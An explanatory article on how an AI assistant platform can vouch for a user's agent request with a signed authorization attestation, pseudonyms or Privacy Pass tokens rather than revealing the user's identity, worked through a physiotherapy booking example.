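# Vouching for AI agent requests: attesting that a request is authorized without revealing the user

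## Why a platform might vouch for a user instead of naming them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person on other computer systems, such as searching a catalogue, filling in a form or placing an order. Many of these tasks involve a company other than the one that runs the agent, and that company's system may itself be an agent. The company that runs the user's agent then has to decide what to tell the other company about the user. It can give the user's name, or it can withhold the name and sign a statement that one of its users made the request and is authorized to make it. This statement is called an attestation, and a platform that issues one vouches for its user.

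The idea comes from an older problem, how websites can keep abusers out without blocking everyone else. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a post by engineers at Cloudflare, which protects websites from hostile traffic, describes how agents make this harder. Requests from a great many people now arrive from a few AI platforms, on the same software and from a narrow range of network addresses. If one person attacks a site through such a platform and the site blocks the source, as sites usually do, every honest user of the platform loses access too. Cloudflare favours a mechanism that identifies platforms to the sites their agents visit, but believes that extending it to individual users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk".

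### A physiotherapy appointment

Dana has a bad knee and asks the assistant on her phone to book a physiotherapist near her home, on a weekday after five, for no more than 70 euros. The company that runs the assistant and holds Dana's account is the vouching platform. It doesn't keep clinic calendars, so it calls a second company's booking agent, which calls a clinic's agent. Both are downstream agents, meaning other parties' services that receive the request and act on it.

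The platform needs to know that the person typing holds Dana's account and that she asked for this booking. It also has her email address, her payment card and the conversation in which she described her knee. The booking agent needs the details of the appointment and some reason to believe that a real customer wants it, because clinics will stop answering a booking company that fills their calendars with invented patients. It doesn't need her name to find a free slot. The clinic's agent needs to know which slot to hold and how likely it is that someone will turn up, or at least pay. The clinic will want Dana's name for its files, but it can get that from her at the front desk, using the booking number. The booking agent therefore has the least use for her name, and it is also the party that sees requests from many users to many clinics.

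### Who is asking, and whether the request may go ahead

Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. An ordinary login does both, but a system can authorize a request without identifying the person making it, just as a cinema usher can accept a ticket without learning the holder's name.

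In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the identity-standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) describes authorization as the central question for a service that receives an agent's request: whether this agent may do this thing, for this party, now. Authentication establishes who is involved. When an agent acts for a person, South counts two authentications, one of the agent's software and one of the person. Somebody must also record that the person wanted to delegate the task. In Dana's case, the platform authenticated her when she logged in, and the booking agent has to authenticate the platform. The dispute is over whether the booking agent must also authenticate Dana.

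Knowing a user's name does not establish that a request is authorized. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence of who or what an agent is, evidence that a person passed authority to it, and evidence that a specific request satisfies the applicable policy in its context. It treats the third as the missing piece. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits what the agent may do. If the booking agent receives Dana's full name and proof that the assistant works for her, it still cannot tell whether she wanted one session or a course of twelve. Proof that an account holder approved one session at up to 70 euros would show this, and it need not include a name.

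### Signatures and keys

Anyone could forge a plain statement of approval, so the platform adds a digital signature, a short piece of data that only the platform can produce and anyone can check.

To be able to sign, the platform generates two long numbers together, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, for instance on its website. When it wants to sign a message $m$, it feeds the message and the private key $sk$ into a signing algorithm:

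$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$$

The output $\sigma$ is the signature, which the platform sends with the message. The receiver runs a second algorithm, $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, using the public key $pk$, and it returns accept or reject. It rejects if even one character of the message has changed in transit. The two keys are mathematically related, but with a sound scheme no present computer can derive the private key from the public one.

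Checking the platform's statement takes only the public key, so the booking agent can verify the statement without being able to forge one. It can also pass the statement to the clinic's agent, which runs the same check. A password shared by the platform and the booking agent would not allow this, because anyone who can use a shared secret to check statements can also use it to forge them.

A signature on a statement shows that somebody with the private key signed that exact statement. Anyone who receives the statement can read it unless the sender also encrypts it. The signature does not show that the statement is true, so if the platform signs a statement that a twelve-year-old is an adult, the signature will still verify.

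### What the platform could send

The most familiar approach is to forward Dana's identity. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a full version, in which a credential contains identifiers for the agent and the user, a definition of the task, and the scope and lifetime of the permission. The software uses biometrics on the device to check that the person present is the agent's owner, then signs the credential with the owner's private key. If the user identifier is Dana's real name, or can be traced to it, the booking agent learns her name and email address, and that she wants treatment for a knee in a particular neighbourhood after five.

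Some of this is useful to both sides. The booking company can send her a reminder, recognise her next time, and pursue her for the fee if she doesn't show up. But it now also holds a record tying her name to a health need, and a name is the easiest way to link one set of records to another. The company could match the record with a purchased marketing file or with the bookings of a sister firm that arranges fertility consultations. A thief who stole the records could do the same. South, who wants agents to be traceable, concedes that the traceability audits require also enables tracking across services and detailed, possibly sensitive profiles of behaviour.

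Identification also lets the receiver treat requesters differently. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a work in progress published for discussion, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) suggest that if every automated visitor had to identify itself, government sites might block programs that track law enforcement, housing sites might block those that look for discrimination, and shops might block those that compare prices. They discuss programs and their operators, but the same concern applies to people who use an assistant. For example, a booking company that knows who is asking can quote Dana a higher price than her neighbour.

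The platform can replace the name with a per-service pseudonym, a stable, random-looking identifier that is different for each receiving service. For example, it can run Dana's account number, the receiving service's name and a secret held by the platform through a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same string, and nobody outside the platform can trace the string to the account without the secret. The booking agent then sees that customer 7f3a9c wanted a physiotherapist in March and a dermatologist in June. It can limit the number of requests from 7f3a9c or refuse them. A restaurant service would know Dana by a different string, so the two companies could not match their records on the identifier alone.

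ChatGPT already does something close to this. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers who connect their services to ChatGPT lists an "anonymized user id" that accompanies each call, for rate limiting and identification. It also lists an anonymized conversation id and a coarse location that can include city and coordinates. The description does not specify whether two services receive the same id for the same person. If they do, they could use it to link their records about that person almost as easily as they could with a name.

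Even a proper per-service pseudonym links a user's requests to one another. Once Dana leaves a phone number for a reminder, or pays with a card in her own name, the booking company can attach that information to 7f3a9c and tie every earlier request under that pseudonym to her too. Developers have ordinary reasons to build such links. In *OpenAI Apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer proposes mapping ChatGPT's anonymous id to his own user records instead of using a login, and asks whether the id might change, which would break the mapping.

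The platform can instead send only an authorization attestation, a signed statement that a request, or the unnamed user behind it, meets certain conditions. Dana's might state that a user with a verified account and a valid payment method has approved one physiotherapy booking of up to 70 euros, and that the attestation is valid for ten minutes. The booking agent learns which platform vouches and what the appointment requires. It receives no identifier that will appear in later requests, so when Dana asks for a dermatologist in June, her request looks as if it could have come from any user of the platform. Rescorla and Barnes aim for the same result for websites. In their design, a website learns who vouched for a visitor but not which visitor it was.

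This leaves the booking company with the least information to combine, but a neighbourhood, an hour and an unusual complaint may still be enough to identify someone. It also takes tools away from the company. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their scheme does not support allow lists, deny lists or the auditing of behaviour, among other uses. The attestation hides Dana only from the companies downstream. The platform still knows who she is and can keep a log of what it signed for her, unless it adopts a system such as Privacy Pass, in which the signer never sees the tokens it signs.

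Besides protecting privacy, a platform may want to keep businesses from bypassing its assistant. A booking company that has Dana's email address can write to her directly next time.

### The case for naming someone

Much current work on agent identity instead holds that every agent should be traceable to a known person or organization. South gives the most detailed reasons. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI applications to outside tools, relied on a procedure that let any program register itself with a server. This produced many clients with no link to a developer, company or anyone else accountable for them. South calls this a critical security flaw because it leaves no audit trail and lets attackers overwhelm a server with mass registrations. On this view, high-security settings should never allow anonymous access.

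Records are also a problem, because when an agent acts for a user today, the service's log often shows the same entry as if the user had acted in person, and an investigator cannot tell the two apart. To fix this, South proposes a credential that names both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out. When agents pass work to other agents, the service at the end of the chain should be able to verify every step back to the original user. In Dana's case, the clinic's agent, two companies away, would be able to trace the request to her.

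Others ask for much the same. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys credentials that tie an agent to its human or organizational owner and leave an auditable chain of accountability back to a human. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarizes recent work as calling for delegation that an auditor can follow and identifiers that link AI systems to accountable parties. Governments have moved in this direction too. Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, identity management should cover agents to establish who is accountable for each of them. A Chinese implementation guide from 2026 calls for a central register where anyone dealing with an agent can look up its developer.

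There is a serious case for naming the user. Suppose someone uses an assistant to reserve forty slots at a small clinic and nobody comes. The clinic can charge, ban or sue the person if it has their name, but if all it has is an attestation, it can only complain to the platform.

Still, the argument from anonymous clients proves less than it may seem to. South objects that nobody accountable stands behind such a client's request, but a company with a known name, a published key and a reputation to lose stands behind Dana's. An attestation therefore meets the demand that each agent be traceable to a known person *or organization*. It fails the stricter demand that the receiving service itself be able to trace the request to the user. The platform can, however, keep a record of the user's identity and open it only under agreed conditions, an arrangement known as identity escrow. South leaves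 room for something like this and mentions cryptographic methods by which an agent could prove, without revealing its identity, that it is allowed to access medical data, for example. South also warns that fitting these methods to existing standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

How much identifying information a receiver can reasonably demand also depends on what could go wrong. A pharmacy dispensing opioids or a bank moving a large sum has good reason to insist on a name. Requiring one for a half-hour physiotherapy appointment seems excessive, at least if someone will pay when the patient doesn't show up.

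### Belief and blame

Whether vouching can replace a name depends on two questions. The first is what the receiver has to believe about the platform. The booking agent can check the signature on Dana's attestation in well under a second, but it has to trust the platform on the things that matter most: whether the platform verified the account carefully, whether Dana approved this booking or the assistant misread her, and whether one person holds five hundred accounts.

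The other question is who is responsible for harm when the receiver never knew the user's name. The clinic with forty empty slots can seek compensation from the booking company, which can seek it from the platform. The platform may be able to identify the user from its records and charge them. If it refuses to name the user, or has built its system so that it cannot identify them, either the platform or the clinic has to pay.

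## What a platform signs and how the downstream agent checks it

In the simplest design, the platform reads Dana's whole request, decides whether it may go ahead, and signs a statement about it with the platform's private key. The statement travels with the request to the booking agent, which checks the statement before looking for a free slot. Web services already exchange signed statements like this, often as JSON Web Tokens, which contain a short header, a list of named fields and a signature over both.

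### Dana's attestation

Without its header and signature, an attestation for Dana's booking could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://assistant.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "iat": 1772532000,
  "exp": 1772532600,
  "jti": "b81f0c5e94d7423a8e60d2f75c19ab34",
  "action": "book_physiotherapy",
  "sessions": 1,
  "max_price_eur": 70,
  "user_meets": ["verified_account", "valid_payment_method"],
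  "request_sha256": "9c1e47...d2a07b",
  "trace_ref": "t-5d90c2e8f1"
}
```

The names `iss`, `aud`, `iat`, `exp` and `jti` come from the JSON Web Token standard, and the others are made up for this example. `iss` identifies the signer, Dana's platform, by its web address. `aud`, short for audience, identifies the intended recipient. `iat` and `exp` are the signing and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970, and are ten minutes apart here. `jti` is the one-time number, a random value that the platform never uses again.

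The next three fields set out the permitted action and the spending limit. They matter because the request, for a physiotherapist near Dana's home on a weekday after five, can't include the final price until someone picks a clinic. `user_meets` lists what the platform claims to have checked about the unnamed user, and the booking agent has to trust those claims.

`request_sha256` ties the attestation to one request. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The platform hashes the exact bytes of the request and signs the result along with the rest of the attestation. The hash doesn't keep the request secret, because someone who obtained only the attestation could hash every combination of neighbourhood, day and hour until one matched.

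`trace_ref` is the trace reference, a random value that the platform stores next to Dana's account in case the booking leads to a complaint. It has to be new each time, because a reused value would work as a pseudonym. It could also serve as the one-time number, but the booking agent can delete that number after ten minutes and may need the trace reference for months.

### The booking agent's checks

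OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for developers who connect their services to ChatGPT, advises them to treat every incoming access token as untrusted until their own server has checked its signature, issuer, audience, expiry, possible replay and permissions. Those tokens come from the service's own login system, but the same checks suit a statement signed by a platform. For Dana's booking they could run in this order:

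1. The booking agent looks up `iss` in its own list of accepted platforms and takes the public key that it holds for that platform. This stops an impostor who signs with his own key and fills in the platform's name.
2. It verifies the signature. This stops forgery, and it also stops anyone from changing 70 to 700 in a genuine attestation.
3. It compares `aud` with its own address. This stops use at another recipient. Otherwise a dishonest company that Dana's assistant had called could take the attestation it received and use it to place a booking elsewhere.
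4. It compares `exp` with the clock, which stops a thief from replaying an attestation that he found in an old log.
5. It hashes the request and compares the result with `request_sha256`. This stops alteration of the request, for example by someone who moves the appointment to another part of town.
6. It checks the request against the permitted action and the limit, and checks the price again when a clinic quotes one. This catches an assistant that asks for twelve sessions when Dana approved one, and a clinic that wants 85 euros.
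7. It searches its memory for `jti`, refuses the request if the number is there, and stores it if not. This stops replay within the ten minutes. Without it, a thief with one copied message could reserve forty slots.

A receiver can easily get the first check wrong. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard for signing the requests of bots and agents, describes a receiver that stores public keys by key number alone, without recording which address each key came from. An attacker can publish a key at his own address, wait for the receiver to store it, and then sign a request that carries a victim's address. The receiver finds the key, verifies the signature and attributes the request to the victim. The victim can't detect this because the receiver never contacts the victim's address. The draft therefore requires receivers to look up the address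 and key as a pair.

The booking agent checks the one-time number last because, if it stored the number before comparing the hash, an attacker could send Dana's attestation with an altered request, fail the check, and still use up the number. Dana's real request would then fail too. The agent can delete each number once its attestation expires, so it needs little memory. At a hundred requests per second and ten minutes' validity, it holds 60,000 numbers of 16 bytes each, or about a megabyte.

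*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard for carrying a user's request between one company's own servers, recommends the same technique but acknowledges that it may not work where several copies of a program share no memory. If the booking company ran twenty such copies, a thief could send the same attestation to each and get twenty bookings. A shared store prevents this, but the company must also allow for legitimate repeats. If a reply gets lost and the platform resends the request, the agent should return the first booking's details instead of refusing or booking twice.

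Two attacks can pass all seven checks. A thief who copies both the attestation and the request and delivers them first will pass, so both must travel over an encrypted connection. A thief who steals the platform's private key can sign anything. Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key. A platform can delete a stolen key from its published list, but receivers keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies of the list. In the draft's sample list, a receiver may keep its copy for a day.

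### Recognising a returning user

If the booking agent needs to recognise returning customers, for instance to allow each of them only three open bookings, the platform can add a per-service pseudonym to the attestation. One way to compute it is

$$p = \mathrm{HMAC}(k,\ u \,\|\, s)$$

Here $u$ is Dana's account number, $s$ is the name of the receiving service, $\|$ puts one string after the other, and $k$ is a long random secret that only the platform holds. The platform also needs a separator between the two strings, or account 12 at a service called "3shop" would get the same pseudonym as account 123 at "shop". HMAC is a standard way to mix a secret into a hash function $H$. It applies the function twice:

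$$\mathrm{HMAC}(k, m) = H\big((k \oplus c_2)\,\|\,H((k \oplus c_1)\,\|\,m)\big)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants and $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Dana keeps her pseudonym at the booking company for as long as the secret and the company's name stay the same.

Suppose the booking company knows Dana as 7f3a9c and a restaurant service knows her as e04d17. To anyone without $k$, the two strings look like independent random values. If the restaurant service has a million customers from this platform, the booking company can't use 7f3a9c to tell which of them is Dana. To test a guess, it would have to compute the HMAC itself, which requires $k$.

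A plain hash of the account number and the service's name would not protect Dana. If account numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion of them, and one modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second. The booking company could find the number that produces its own string for Dana, then hash that number with the restaurant's name to get the restaurant's string for her.

The platform must also choose $s$ itself. If services could name themselves, two of them could agree on one name and receive matching pseudonyms. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, faces the same problem with its pairwise identifiers, which work much like these pseudonyms. The login provider gives each service a different identifier for the same user, and by default it separates services by host name. But a company can register several sites as one sector, and all of them then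 receive the same identifier. A booking company and its sister firm could match their customers this way without violating the standard. The provider also sends the user's name and email address if the service asks for them and the user agrees, and services can then match users by email address even if their pairwise identifiers differ.

With each call to a service connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), ChatGPT sends an anonymized user id for rate limiting and identification in a field called `openai/subject`. The developer in the forum thread *OpenAI Apps* receives "v1/" followed by a UUID, a standard 128-bit identifier. This format doesn't show how OpenAI derives the value.

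The field is an unsigned string in the body of the call, so it proves nothing on its own. Anyone who can reach an unprotected server can invent a UUID and send it. The field becomes evidence only if the service also confirms that the call comes from ChatGPT, which it can do by verifying the certificate ChatGPT presents when it opens a connection. The service then knows that OpenAI attributes the call to a particular user, which is enough to limit how many requests each user can make.

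It still isn't an authorization attestation. The field does not show that the user approved this particular action, has a valid payment method, or holds only one account. The booking agent also can't pass the proof on to a clinic, because the certificate authenticates the connection and produces no signed statement. OpenAI asks developers to keep authenticating users with an ordinary login, and recommends one for anything that writes data or exposes a customer's records. A booking writes data, so under this guidance Dana would have to log in at the booking company. ChatGPT also does not support the standard OAuth procedure that would let a platform present its own signed assertion instead of that login.

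The field is also a poor basis for customer accounts. soham_haldar (2026), in *Is subject from _meta["openai/subject"] permanent?* also asks whether the value is permanent, and OpenAI's reference doesn't answer the question. In another thread, *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*, a developer reports that the id and all the other details sent with it had stopped arriving. A service that used the id in place of a login could no longer have recognized its customers.

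According to OpenAI's reference, ChatGPT sends an id for the user's organization, if there is one, along with the user id, conversation id and location. For someone who uses ChatGPT through a small employer, the organization id narrows the possible users to a few colleagues.

### From the booking agent to the clinic

The clinic's agent can verify the signature on Dana's attestation, but it has to reject the attestation at the third check because `aud` contains the booking agent's address. The platform couldn't have entered the clinic's address, since it didn't know which clinic the booking agent would choose. The booking company can solve this by vouching to the clinic in its own name and attaching Dana's attestation as supporting evidence. The clinic then relies mainly on the booking company. Alternatively, the booking agent can ask the platform for a second attestation addressed to the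 clinic.

OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to an account at another service, has a procedure that fits the second route. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a request in which a program submits the token it received, names the service it will call next, and gets back a new token for that service, possibly with narrower permissions.

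The new token can take two forms. Under delegation, the `sub` field identifies the user and the `act` field identifies the program acting for her, so the clinic would see both a customer and the booking agent. Under impersonation, there is no `act` field, so the clinic could not tell the booking agent from Dana. When a request passes through more companies, the `act` fields nest to form a history. The receiver may base its decision only on the latest actor, and the earlier ones are informational.

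How much of Dana's identity reaches the clinic depends on what the platform puts in `sub`. Most of the specification's examples use an email address. One uses a random-looking string, but the same token grants access to the user's email, profile, phone number and address. Jones and colleagues advise issuers to include as little information as they can, and they expressly allow a token that represents an anonymous or pseudonymous user. Dana's platform could therefore use a pseudonym made for the clinic, or a fresh random value. The specification leaves the companies to decide whose tokens to trust.

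For this second hop, South notes that MCP doesn't fully standardize how a server called by an agent should authenticate itself to the next service, and that developers often write their own solutions. In the OAuth proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing specifications have no consistent way, across token types, to describe a program that acts for a user.

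Dana's attestation most closely resembles the transaction token described by Tulshibagwale and colleagues. Their sample token authorizes the purchase of 100 Microsoft shares, carries a unique transaction number and expires after six minutes. Each server that handles the order checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged, so no server along the way can turn 100 shares into 1,000. But the token is valid only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, such as one company's servers. When Dana's request arrives, the booking company could exchange her attestation for a transaction token to use among its own machines, but it could not send that token to the clinic. For requests that cross into another domain, Tulshibagwale and colleagues refer to a separate draft.

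Transaction tokens also contain more information about the user. The `sub` field is required and must be unique within the domain. A random value for each booking would probably satisfy that rule, though the draft is meant to preserve the user's identity along the chain. The sample also includes the caller's network address, which the draft describes as personal information in many cases, and a note that the user logged in by face recognition. In Dana's case the address would be the platform server's, so it would reveal little about her.

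Tulshibagwale and colleagues published the latest revision of the draft in July 2026. The responsible group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has reached consensus on it and plans to submit it for approval in December. A proposed extension, IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds one field for the agent and another for the person or system that set it to work. Only an agent that operates independently may leave out the second field, so an agent that works for Dana would have to include some identifier for her.

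### Signing for the platform alone

Web Bot Auth, the scheme in Meunier and Major's draft, identifies the company behind a bot and omits the user. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) separates this task from two others that people tend to merge with it: identifying a registered user's account, and proving an attribute without revealing an identity. Dana's attestation does the last of these.

The agent adds three headers to its web request. One holds the signature, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one gives the web address where the platform publishes its keys. The receiver fetches the keys from that address and verifies the signature. It can then allow, limit or block requests based on that address, as websites do today with network addresses. The scheme adds no user details, but the request still contains Dana's neighbourhood and preferred hours.

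Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the request is authorized, and that the protocol does not authenticate human users. The signature must cover the name of the receiving site, but the agent can leave out the page and the body. Anyone who sees such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. To protect the body, the agent must add a hash of it. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no body, but a booking request needs the hash.

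The two kinds of statement can be combined. The draft lets an agent sign extra headers, so Dana's platform could put her attestation in one of them. The outer signature would then identify the platform and bind the attestation to the web request, and the attestation would supply the approval and the spending limit.

### What the platform learns

The attestation is strong because it is specific, but the platform must read a request to sign specific statements about it. To fill in `aud`, the platform must know that Dana's request goes to the booking company. It must also have the full text to compute the hash and know what she is buying to enforce the limit. If the booking agent returns for a second attestation, the platform also learns the clinic's name.

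The assistant's platform already has much of this information, since Dana typed her request into its app. But signing adds an orderly record, with a trace reference that links each entry to her account. Over a year, the record might show requests to a physiotherapist, a dermatologist, a divorce lawyer and a lender. Each downstream company sees only its own request, under a different pseudonym or none, but the platform sees them all, and so would a hacker, a court or the platform's own advertising department if they obtained the record.

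The platform could delete its logs to avoid keeping such a record, but Dana would have to trust it to do so, and the trace reference would no longer lead to anyone. Blind signatures, the basis of one form of Privacy Pass, would prevent such a record, but the platform could not see the token it was signing, so it could not check that the token contained the right recipient, the hash of Dana's request or her limit of 70 euros.

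## Privacy Pass: tokens signed without being seen

Privacy Pass is a protocol in which one party signs a token for a user without seeing the token. A service that later receives the token can check the signature, but the signer can't tell which user it signed that token for. The signer therefore can't build the kind of record that Dana's platform accumulates when it signs her attestations.

*Privacy Pass* (Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) described the first version, designed to help people who browse through Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses behind a small number of shared ones. As on today's AI platforms, one attacker could damage a shared address's reputation for everyone else, and honest users then had to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. At the time, Cloudflare challenged 17% of requests from Tor users, compared with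 about 1% of all its requests. Under the scheme, a user who solved one CAPTCHA received a batch of tokens to use instead of solving more.

CAPTCHAs have since lost much of their value. According to Mozilla, bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people do. But a token can also show that a user has passed a different check. Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass* documentation mentions proof of age and proof of a subscription. For an AI platform, the natural check is a login.

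### Four roles and two phases

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work among four roles. The client is the software that acts for the user. The attester checks that the client has a required property, such as a valid account or a genuine device. The issuer holds the signing key and signs tokens for clients that passed the check. The origin is the service that receives the tokens (the booking agent, in Dana's case).

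A request then goes through these steps:

1. The client contacts the origin, which replies with a challenge that names the issuer it accepts.
2. The client proves to the attester that it has the required property.
3. The client generates a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and combines it with a hash of the challenge. It disguises, or blinds, the result and sends it to the issuer, usually through the attester.
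4. The issuer signs the blinded value and returns it.
5. The client removes the blinding and now has a token.
6. The client repeats its request with the token attached. The origin verifies the signature, checks that the token matches its challenge, and checks that it hasn't seen the nonce before.

Steps 2 to 5 are issuance, and the exchange with the origin is redemption. If the origin's challenge allows it, the client can fetch a batch of tokens in advance and go straight from the challenge to step 6. This saves time and makes it harder to match an issuance with a redemption by their timing.

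The origin trusts the issuer to sign only for approved clients, and the issuer trusts the attester to check clients properly. The client trusts the attester, which may know the user's name, to keep that name confidential. The client assumes that the issuer and the origin are hostile.

One company can fill several roles. In the first deployment, Cloudflare was the attester, issuer and origin. Davidson and colleagues advise against using a login as the check in this arrangement, because the same company would then hold both the user's identity and the record of where the tokens were used.

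### Signing a number without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures for untraceable payments. *RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, specifies the version that Privacy Pass uses, which builds on RSA, an old and widely used signature scheme.

An RSA public key consists of two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and the private key is a third number, $d$. All arithmetic is modulo $n$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The owner chooses the keys so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives back the original number. An ordinary signature on a message $m$ is $s = m^d \bmod n$, and anyone can check it by confirming that $s^e \bmod n$ equals $m$.

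For a blind signature, the client picks a random number $r$, the blinding factor, and sends the issuer

$$z = m \cdot r^e \bmod n$$

The issuer raises this to the power $d$, as it would with any message:

$$z^d = m^d \cdot r^{ed} = m^d \cdot r \pmod n$$

The client divides by $r$ and is left with $m^d$, an ordinary signature on $m$.

As an example with small numbers, let $n = 3233$, $e = 17$ and $d = 2753$. The client wants a signature on the message 2790 and picks the blinding factor 2.

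- The client computes $2^{17} \bmod 3233 = 1752$, then $2790 \times 1752 \bmod 3233 = 3017$, and sends 3017.
- The issuer computes $3017^{2753} \bmod 3233 = 130$ and returns 130.
- The client divides 130 by 2 and gets 65.
- Anyone can now confirm that $65^{17} \bmod 3233 = 2790$, so 65 is a valid signature on 2790.

The issuer has seen 3017 and 130. Suppose it later sees two tokens, one with message 2790 and signature 65, the other with message 1096 and signature 10. The first fits its record if the blinding factor was 2. The second fits if the factor was 13, because $1096 \times 13^{17} \bmod 3233$ is also 3017, and 130 divided by 13 is 10. Practically any valid token fits the record with some blinding factor, and the client chose its factor at random, so the issuer can't use the record to tell which token it signed, no matter how much computing power it has.

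Real keys use an $n$ of 2048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits. Real clients also hash and pad the message before blinding it, because bare RSA lets anyone multiply two signatures to get a valid signature on a third message. Someone who holds the signatures 65 and 10 can multiply them to get 650, which is a valid signature on $2790 \times 1096 \bmod 3233 = 2655$, a message that the issuer never signed. With padding, the product of two messages is almost never a correctly padded message. A limit on the number of tokens works only if a client that receives 100 signatures can't turn them into 101 tokens. Denis and colleagues cite a proof that it can't, under an assumption about the difficulty of RSA.

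They also warn that an issuer with a deliberately malformed key could learn something about a message it can guess. The nonce protects against this because nobody can guess its 32 random bytes.

### Tokens from a secret function

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues) standardizes two kinds of token, one using blind RSA and the other using a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF).

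A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key and produces an output that looks random to anyone without the key. HMAC, which Dana's platform can use to compute her pseudonyms, is an example. In an oblivious pseudorandom function, the client learns the output for its input, while the key holder learns nothing about the input. The client converts the nonce and the other token data into an element $T$ of a mathematical group, picks a random $r$, and sends $P = T^r$. The issuer applies its secret key $k$ and returns $Q = P^k$. The client then removes the exponent $r$ from $Q$ to get $T^k$, from which it computes the token.

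An issuer could cheat by using a special key for Dana. Her tokens would verify only under that key, so the issuer would recognize them. The "verifiable" part prevents this. The issuer publishes $Y = X^k$, where $X$ is a fixed element of the group, and proves that the same $k$ connects $P$ to $Q$. To do so it picks a random $t$, computes $A = X^t$ and $B = P^t$, and sends the client two numbers:

$$c = H(X, Y, P, Q, A, B), \qquad s = t - ck \bmod q$$

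Here $H$ is a hash function and $q$ is the number of elements in the group. The client computes $X^sY^c$ and $P^sQ^c$. If the issuer used the right key, these equal $A$ and $B$, and hashing them with the other values gives $c$ again. The client learns nothing useful about $k$. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues adapted the proof so that a single proof covers a whole batch of tokens. The client still has to make sure the issuer publishes the same $Y$ to everyone.

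Checking a VOPRF token takes the issuer's private key, and anyone who has that key can also make tokens. The booking company would have to ask the issuer to check each token, or the issuer would have to trust the company with the key. Checking a blind RSA token takes only the public key, so the company can do it alone. The company doesn't need the issuer's permission either, because the issuer never learns which service asked for the token.

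### What tokens cost and where they fall short

In October 2025, Cloudflare published measurements of both kinds, for a single token:

| | Blind RSA | VOPRF |
|---|---|---|
| Client to issuer | 256 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Issuer to client | 256 bytes | 96 bytes |
| Issuer's computing time | 2.69 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Client to origin, at redemption | 300 bytes | 96 bytes |
| Time to verify | 0.037 ms | 0.057 ms |

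A VOPRF issuer working in batches of a thousand spends 0.099 ms on each token and returns about 32 bytes for it. A batch therefore takes about a tenth of a second of the issuer's time and 64 kilobytes of traffic, while a thousand blind RSA tokens take 2.7 seconds and about 500 kilobytes. Cloudflare ran its VOPRF test on a smaller group than the one Celi and colleagues specify, so standard tokens would be somewhat larger than those in the table.

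This doesn't matter for one physiotherapy appointment, but it adds up for a platform whose agents make thousands of requests per user. Issuing ten tokens takes about ten times as much work as issuing one, and the issuer does that work even for tokens that nobody spends. This growth in work is the first of three limits that lead Cloudflare to call Privacy Pass only a partial solution for agents.

A user also can't safely spend the same token at two services. Suppose the platform allows Dana 100 tokens an hour. Ideally, she could make up to 100 requests to each service. But if she gives the booking agent and a restaurant service the same token, they can compare nonces and see that they share a customer. So either her 100 tokens have to cover all services, or the issuer has to sign another 100 for each one.

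Finally, nobody can withdraw an individual token once the client has it. If the booking agent recognizes an attack on the third request, it can refuse that request, but the attacker still has 97 tokens that look like everyone else's. The issuer can cancel them by changing its key, but this also cancels every honest user's tokens. Mozilla describes the same problem and adds that trying to invalidate tokens more selectively can put users' privacy at risk. Cloudflare's documentation still describes production uses of tokens for rate limiting as in development. Newer credentials that a client can present many times are designed to remove these limits.

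### The AI platform as attester

Cloudflare makes the AI platform the attester. The user logs in to the platform, which then lets her fetch a limited number of tokens from the issuer. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit, because the issuer can stop trusting a platform it finds too generous with tokens.

For Dana, the issuer could be a separate company such as Cloudflare, which runs public issuers. If her phone ran the client, the platform would see her account, the issuer would see a blinded number, and the booking agent would see a request with a token. No single company could link all three. The platform wouldn't learn where she used the token, provided that the issuer also serves other companies. Otherwise, the platform could tell from any token request passing through it that the token was for the booking company.

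But Dana's assistant runs on the platform's own servers, and Cloudflare observes that most agents currently depend on models in large data centres. The platform therefore controls the client as well. It picks the nonce and the blinding factor, stores the finished token, and sends it to the booking agent. It can record the nonce next to Dana's account number and look it up later, so the blinding doesn't stop the platform from linking the token to her.

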